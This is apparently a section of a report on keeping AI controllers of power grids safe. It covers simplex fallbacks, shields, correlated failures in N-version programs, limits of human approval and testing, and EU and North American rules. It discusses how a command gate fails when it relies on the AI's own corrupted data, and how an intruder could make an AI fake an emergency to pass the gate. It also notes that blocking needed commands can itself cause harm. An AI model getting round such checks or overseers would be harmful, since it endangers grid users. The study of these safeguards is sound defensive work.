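Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct, and a slow one that they have proved correct. A small checker, also proved correct, lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is correct even if the fast program is full of errors.

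Controlling a machine is harder because nobody can tell from a command alone whether it is the right one. Sha's rule is to allow a command unless it might take the machine outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. The Boeing 777 follows this rule. It has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a second controller based on the older, simpler one from the 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range that the second can handle. Engineers have since used the same pattern in spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for systems built on models such as LLMs, since testing beforehand cannot reveal everything they might do.

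For the solar network, the simple controller can be a table of safe limits for each season and hour, with a rule that lowers them when meters show a high voltage. The AI must leave it enough time to act:

v + r × T ≤ 1.05

Here v is the voltage, r is the fastest rise per minute that engineers expect, and T is the number of minutes the simple controller needs. If r is 0.002 and T is 5, the AI has to keep the voltage at or below 1.04. Equipment that follows CSIP-AUS normally applies a new limit within 15 seconds, but it takes about five minutes to return to its default if communications have failed, so T should be the longer time.

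According to Sha, engineers must verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time and works correctly despite the faults they expect. The solar network's table should therefore run on its own computer with its own credentials, and it should take voltage readings from smart meters instead of using the AI's estimate.

Operators need practice with the fallback. A few times a year, the company should switch the AI off with little notice and have its staff run the network from the table for a day, with some communications also out of service. Blackout drills on military bases revealed faults that routine generator tests had missed, and a fallback that nobody has used under realistic conditions may have similar undetected faults.

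### Looking more than one step ahead

A gate that checks only the next state can approve a command that leaves no safe command afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, while everything still looks normal.

Their solution is a shield, which engineers compute in advance for a controller that learns by trial and error. They treat safety as a game between the controller and its surroundings. A standard way to solve the game is to start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove some:

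1. Remove every state from which a possible disturbance could force the system out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does.
2. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield permits any command that keeps the system inside the final set. It can give the controller a list of safe commands to choose from, or correct an unsafe command after the controller has chosen it.

In the example of the city with three 400 MW lines and 750 MW of demand, a gate that looks one step ahead lets the AI open one line, but a shield that counts the loss of another line as a possible disturbance blocks the action. The N-1 rule is in effect a simple shield.

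A shield needs a simplified model of the grid that errs on the side of caution, and it has to cover every state. Because 600 homes with only two possible limits each have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, engineers would have to compute the shield for the total export on each section of line instead. It would protect the network only to the extent that their model was accurate.

### Programs that fail together

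The AI, the gate and the simple controller protect the network only if they don't make the same mistake. One traditional approach is N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes the programs fail independently.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and they published the results in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference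 program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests, a tenth as many. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

A second program can add little protection if it fails in the same tests as the first. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed in 323 tests, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

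The programmers made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because the specification was at fault. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. According to *GURU*, the nuclear industry still relies on different designs to defend against software faults, because identical copies all contain the same fault.

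The question is practical again because LLMs have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Versions from one LLM would probably share more errors than versions from 27 students. For the solar network, it is safer to choose deliberately how the components differ. The AI can work from the solar units' data and the network twin, while the gate checks smart meters and the simple controller uses a table that engineers calculated by hand.

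### Can a person catch the errors?

An operator can't approve every command, because South Australia has 27,000 flexible customers and each one gets a limit for each of the day's 288 time steps, or about 7.8 million limits a day in total. But the limits go out a day ahead, so an operator can approve the next day's total for each local network.

Human approval works for decisions that can wait. Operators have up to 30 minutes to restore N-1 security after losing a line, which leaves time to read the measurements and phone a neighbouring utility. In Spain in 2025, 57 seconds passed between the start of the final voltage rise and the first large disconnection. An operator asked to approve a command in that time could do little more than trust the AI's recommendation.

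People may trust a machine even when they have time to check it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took their alarms' silence to mean that nothing was wrong, despite a series of phone calls to the contrary. So people in a real control room can defer to a program much simpler than an AI, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

The gate experiments by Mylonas and colleagues did not test human approval either, because a test program gave the approvals. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. An agent that changes over time and passes work to other agents becomes harder to understand, and its operator has less time to intervene.

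A utility can measure how often its operators reject unsafe requests by occasionally putting one in the queue, with the gate set to block it whatever the operator decides. If an operator rejects 45 of 50 such requests, the observed rejection rate is 90%, and the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Showing the meter readings before the AI's recommendation should also help, because the operator can then form a view first.

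### When refusing a command is dangerous

A power grid has no equivalent of a railway's red signal, because power continues to flow while the gate blocks a command. Blocking every doubtful command is therefore not always the safest policy for a grid, although it works on a railway. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs check each other. If their results differ, the signals turn red and the trains stop safely.

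In 2003, operators in Ohio failed to disconnect customers in time to contain the blackout, though they had not caused it with a wrong command. Failing to act can also do harm when solar exports are too high. Rooftop solar in South Australia has at times produced 113% of the state's demand, according to SA Power Networks. If a gate blocked a command to lower exports at such a moment because the data seemed unreliable, the surplus would remain.

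*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports tests on a simulated 14-bus grid. A program that chose commands at random, with a check that blocked unsafe ones, kept the grid running for an average of 102 steps out of 200. A trained program with a safety check lasted 188. The check prevented harmful commands but did not supply the helpful ones that the grid needed. This is only indirect evidence about a program that refuses to act, because choosing at random is not the same as refusing.

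The decision depends on the harm on each side. If p is the probability that a command is wrong, blocking it is better only when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

H is the harm if the gate releases a wrong command, and B is the harm if it blocks a necessary one. Suppose an AI proposes cutting off 200 MW of customers for an hour to prevent a blackout of 5,000 MW for ten hours. Counting only lost energy, H is 200 megawatt-hours and B is 50,000. The gate should block the command only if the probability that the command is wrong exceeds B/(H + B), which is about 99.6%.

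An intruder could exploit this rule by making the AI report an emergency, so the gate has to confirm the emergency from its own measurements. The gate also needs a better option than refusing when the data are doubtful, such as handing control to the simple controller and calling an operator. When the meters show a high voltage, it can also accept weaker evidence for lowering exports than for raising them, as long as the change stays within the cap.

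### Commands that are hard to undo

Operators can test a small change to an export limit, but they can't partly open a transmission line. A breaker can close again within seconds, but a cascade may already have begun by then, so the careful checking has to come before the command.

In the three-line example, the remaining two lines can securely bring in 400 MW after one opens. If the city has 200 MW of its own generation, operators can take a line out of service only when demand is 600 MW or less. They can prepare in steps that are easy to reverse:

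1. Start the city's generators and reduce the transfer to 400 MW or less.
2. Confirm the new flows with meters at both ends of the lines.
3. Run a contingency analysis of the grid as it will be with the line open.
4. Have a second person check the breaker positions through a separate channel, such as a call to the substation.
5. Open the line.

An AI can propose the time and prepare the first three steps, but it should have no credentials for the last step. A device at the substation can also reject a remote command to open one line while another is out. The device must not block the protective relays, which have to open any line with a short circuit.

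| Command | Can a small part be tried first? | If it is wrong | Who should release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change export limits | Yes | Restore the old limits within minutes | The gate, within a total that a person approved |
| Change a power station's output | Yes | Correct it within minutes | The gate, within a total that a person approved |
| Open a transmission line | No | A cascade may start before the line is back | Two people, after a contingency analysis |
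| Change a relay setting | No | The error may stay hidden until the next fault | Protection engineers, after a test on a spare relay |

During a cascading failure, there isn't time for two people to approve opening a line. Emergencies that fast need automatic schemes with fixed rules, such as disconnecting customers when the frequency falls. An AI could recommend which schemes to switch on a day ahead.

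Evidence from computer networks supports giving an AI permission for one function at a time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on LLM agents that help run networks and cloud services. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change settings or work without a person. It recommends that each increase in authority have its own list of tools, independent checks, limits and plan for reversing a change. An AI that has handled export limits well should therefore still need separate permission to open power lines.

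### What testing can prove

TwinGridShield's gate released no unsafe command in 500 trials. When n trials produce no failures, a common formula gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 500 trials, this is about 0.8%, so the result is compatible with up to eight unsafe commands per thousand. The simpler 3/N rule gives 0.6% because it sets only an upper limit, with no allowance for error at the lower end.

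An AI that updates one local network every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. At the upper bound, about 800 of them would be unsafe. To show that the AI makes at most one unsafe decision a year, the company would need about 315,000 trials without a failure. To show at most one a year across 1,000 such networks, the company would need about 315 million.

Bad software can also pass short tests. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed in almost 1% of the million tests, and a program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 tests. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They argued that using several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because no feasible experiment can show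 that the programs fail independently at the low failure rates required.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker looks for the rare case that fails, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against attack. An agent with a memory also changes as it works, and Richard and colleagues propose that test results for such systems expire.

Engineers can prove more about the gate than about the AI. If export limits move in steps of 0.5 kW, each of the 600 homes has 18 permitted values, which makes 10,800 possible settings for individual homes. A computer can test them all. Combined with a proof that covers invalid input, these tests can establish that the gate never sends a limit above 10 kW. They don't prove that the voltage will be safe, because that depends on the twin, the meters and the weather.

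The rest of the evidence has to come from operating the AI. The company can first let it make proposals that nobody carries out, and then give it control of 20 homes. About three years without an unsafe decision would support a rate of no more than one a year. Starting with 20 homes limits the damage an unsafe decision can do, but it doesn't shorten the time needed.

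## Rules and official guidance for AI in power systems

Utilities still choose most of the safeguards around an AI's write access themselves. Nine government agencies have published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The European Union has a binding law, but its duties for AI in electricity supply start only on 2 December 2027. North America's mandatory standards already apply to control rooms, but NERC drafted nearly all of the cybersecurity standards before generative AI became common.

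### Advice from nine agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) came out on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with Australia's cybersecurity centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It has four principles for companies that run critical infrastructure:

1. Understand AI and its particular risks, and train staff to check its output.
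2. Use AI in OT only where it suits the task better than an established tool, and protect the data it needs.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Keep people involved in oversight, and plan for the AI's failure.

The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They reason that an LLM can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions. They use "safety" to mean protection from physical harm, so the warning covers an LLM that decides whether a breaker may open, but probably not one that drafts a maintenance schedule.

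The general advice for AI is to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This still allows systems like Swissgrid's autopilot, which activates balancing energy without approval. When an AI changes control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or points at which a person can step in.

If the AI fails, the process should return to conventional automation or manual control, and the company should decide beforehand how bad the AI's output must be to trigger this. The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose their manual skills. Ukrainian crews needed those skills in 2015, when they restored power by closing breakers by hand.

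The agencies prefer that OT systems push measurements out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network that an intruder could use. This works well for an AI that only reads data or gives advice. An AI with write access also needs a route to send commands to the equipment, and that route needs its own protection.

Two smaller recommendations address weaknesses seen in earlier attacks. The first is to log the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from people and other machines. In Ukraine, the intruders' commands looked routine because they came from valid operator accounts. The second is for buyers to require vendors to disclose any AI in their products and to let the operator switch it off.

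According to the document's disclaimer, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary". A utility can write the advice into its contracts, but regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

### When the EU treats grid AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing and operating that supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives two ways for a component to qualify:

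- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The provider determines a system's intended purpose. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, automation or convenience, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the provider calls it an optimiser.

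The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), AI is high-risk under this heading only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is a company that a member state has designated as a "critical entity". The table shows how the Commission would classify some systems for electricity grids.

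| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Runs cameras, radar or drones that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts imbalances for 15-minute intervals | No |
| Watches grid networks for cyberattacks | No |

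The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, because an operator who checks an anomaly may well then make a decision about grid stability. The operator's involvement can't be the whole difference, since the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification under the draft.

The imbalance forecast is also a doubtful case. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the supply of electricity, but finds no direct link between the forecast and such harm. The failure of FirstEnergy's alarm program was also only indirectly linked to the 2003 blackout, because all it did was leave people uninformed.

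None of the AI systems in the Commission's electricity examples sends commands to breakers or power stations, but its road traffic examples suggest how it might treat one that did. An AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By that reasoning, an AI that opens breakers at a critical entity would probably be high-risk. It is less certain how the Commission would classify an AI that sets export limits for rooftop solar, because the provider could describe its purpose as either preventing dangerous voltages or making better use of the network.

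The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They date from May 2026, before the new definition took effect. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the final version is expected by the end of 2026.

### What the Act requires, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and design it to record logs. The system must allow effective human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. A utility that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. A utility that builds its own AI has both sets of duties.

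Under the part of the Act that covers electricity, providers generally assess their own compliance. The amendment lists systems for outside assessors, but the only ones it includes from that part are biometric systems.

Providers must also report serious incidents, but the definition may leave out most blackouts. It includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Iberian blackout was serious, but operators restored the transmission grid within 16 hours, so it may not count as irreversible. If an AI caused a similar blackout, it might qualify only because of harm to people or property, which the definition also covers. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, such as a program that only runs a base's microgrid.

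These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it keeps up to date.

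A system in service on 2 December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The provider can also keep selling new units of the unchanged model. A utility that installs an AI in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to a new product a month later. Companies often retrain AI models, so whether a system keeps its exemption will often depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

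The Act also does not settle who pays for damage. The Florence School of Regulation explains that EU product liability rules now cover software, but not damage that a faulty AI causes to the electricity network it was meant to improve. A network company would have to seek compensation under national law, which differs between member states.

### How North American standards apply to an AI tool

According to a post on the industry site Energy Central, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards neither permit nor forbid AI. How they apply to an AI tool depends on what the computer running it can do to the grid.

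A computer falls under the main CIP rules if its failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, affect equipment that the high-voltage grid needs. Utilities then rank their systems as high, medium or low impact. An AI that could open breakers from a large control centre would rank as high impact. The agent that reviews the next day's outages at the California ISO might fall outside the rules because its mistakes, though potentially harmful, take hours to have an effect.

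The utility must authorise software changes to high- and medium-impact systems and verify that its security controls still work. For high-impact systems, it must normally test the change first. These checks can reveal that an update has given intruders a new way in, but they don't measure whether the updated AI gives worse advice. A utility would find it hard to meet these requirements with an LLM that the developer updates remotely without the utility's approval.

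Under NERC's operating standards, the utility is responsible for keeping the grid within operating limits, whatever software its staff use, and certified human operators must run the control room. The standards generally do not apply to the company that sold the AI.

NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the stricter rules for high- and medium-impact systems. It lists low-impact systems, outside operators and newly registered solar, wind and battery plants among the growing gaps in coverage. NERC now registers these plants if they total at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. Rooftop solar connects at a much lower voltage, so it is not registered, even when one cloud platform can reach many homes. US states regulate most local networks, and their rules vary.

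The newest federal steps deal with AI only indirectly. FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified CIP standards in March. Virtualization lets one physical computer run several separate systems, and a utility could host an AI tool this way. The order governs how utilities secure such computers but does not address what an AI on them may decide. The AI-related standards that NERC sent to FERC in November 2026 treat data centres as large customers and do not cover the use of AI as a control-room tool.

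### Would the rules require independent evidence?

In the experiments with solar export requests, a gate that relied on the same false data as the AI let most unsafe requests through. A useful rule would therefore require evidence from a source that the AI's data cannot corrupt.

CISA's guidance comes closest, because it recommends alternative sensors and advises training staff to check an AI's output against readings such as voltage. But alternative sensors are only one of its three options for an AI that changes control logic. A utility could follow the advice by choosing a safety threshold instead and calculating it from the same false data, but that threshold would be little better than the gate that failed.

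The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and attacks. This may lead a careful provider to add independent measurements, but the Act does not require them. The technical standards, which are unfinished, could require them, and may be the easiest place to add the requirement without changing the law.

The CIP standards protect measurements on covered systems from tampering, but they don't require a second source for those measurements. They would do little about false data from solar companies' cloud platforms, which they mostly don't cover.

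NERC's standard TOP-010 requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm program has failed, and its explanatory text adds that a stall of the alarm program should not disable the monitor. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. TOP-010 could serve as a precedent for requiring that the check on an AI's commands keep working when the AI's own data are wrong.

### Would they limit many sites acting at once?

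None of the three sets of rules caps how much equipment a single AI model may change at the same time across companies. CISA mentions that tighter coupling between automated actions raises the risk of cascading failure, but it advises each company separately.

One advantage of the AI Act is that it places duties on the provider as well as the user. A provider must keep monitoring its product after the sale, so it could notice the same fault at several utilities. This helps when a fault appears at one site first, but it would not help if a faulty update made every site cut its output in the same minute.

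Under the CIP standards, a control centre faces stricter security rules once the power plants it operates total 1,500 MW in one interconnection. Each control centre is counted separately, even if several use the same AI model. If ten companies each ran 1,000 MW with the same model, it would control 10,000 MW, but none of the companies would reach the threshold.

Grid operators could close this gap by treating all the sites that one AI model controls as a single element in their contingency analysis. They would need to know which companies use which model and version. CISA already advises companies to keep an inventory of their AI components. A regulator could require companies to share this inventory with the grid operator. Sharing it would cost far less than testing every model.

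### The case for and against stricter duties

EU legislators narrowed and delayed their AI rules because they thought the old definition might cover more systems than the danger justified, and because compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. They say the changes do not lower the level of protection, but that is hard to accept for the 16 months of delay, or for systems that companies install before the deadline.

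According to the Florence School of Regulation, some researchers and companies often make the opposite complaint, that the definition of a safety component is too narrow and may leave out uses such as managing customers' demand. A program that switches thousands of car chargers on and off can remove as much demand as a group of data centres, even though it may look like a convenience for the chargers' owners.

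NERC observed in a white paper, according to the American Public Power Association, that running the grid demands more and more attention and abstract reasoning from operators, which leads many to consider AI. A rule that delayed a good alarm tool could leave operators worse informed. That risk is a strong argument for light rules on AI that gives advice, but a weaker one for AI with write access, where the main danger is a wrong command.

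Detailed rules can also become outdated. NERC acknowledges that its cybersecurity standards have not kept up with changes in the industry. A standard that specified how to test today's LLMs might be obsolete by the time it took effect. A standard that required independent evidence for each command would stay useful longer, because it would apply to any program.

Voluntary rules have worked poorly in the power industry, both before the 2003 blackout and with data centres, which kept disconnecting together after NERC's first alert. Waiting for AI to cause a large failure before making its rules binding would repeat the same mistake.

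The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control, with a focus on energy. Write access, meaning the ability to send commands to equipment, would be a clearer criterion than the EU's test of intended purpose. An engineer can list the commands a program can send and the megawatts they affect, while its intended purpose depends partly on how the provider describes it. Duties could then increase with the total power that one model can change across all companies.
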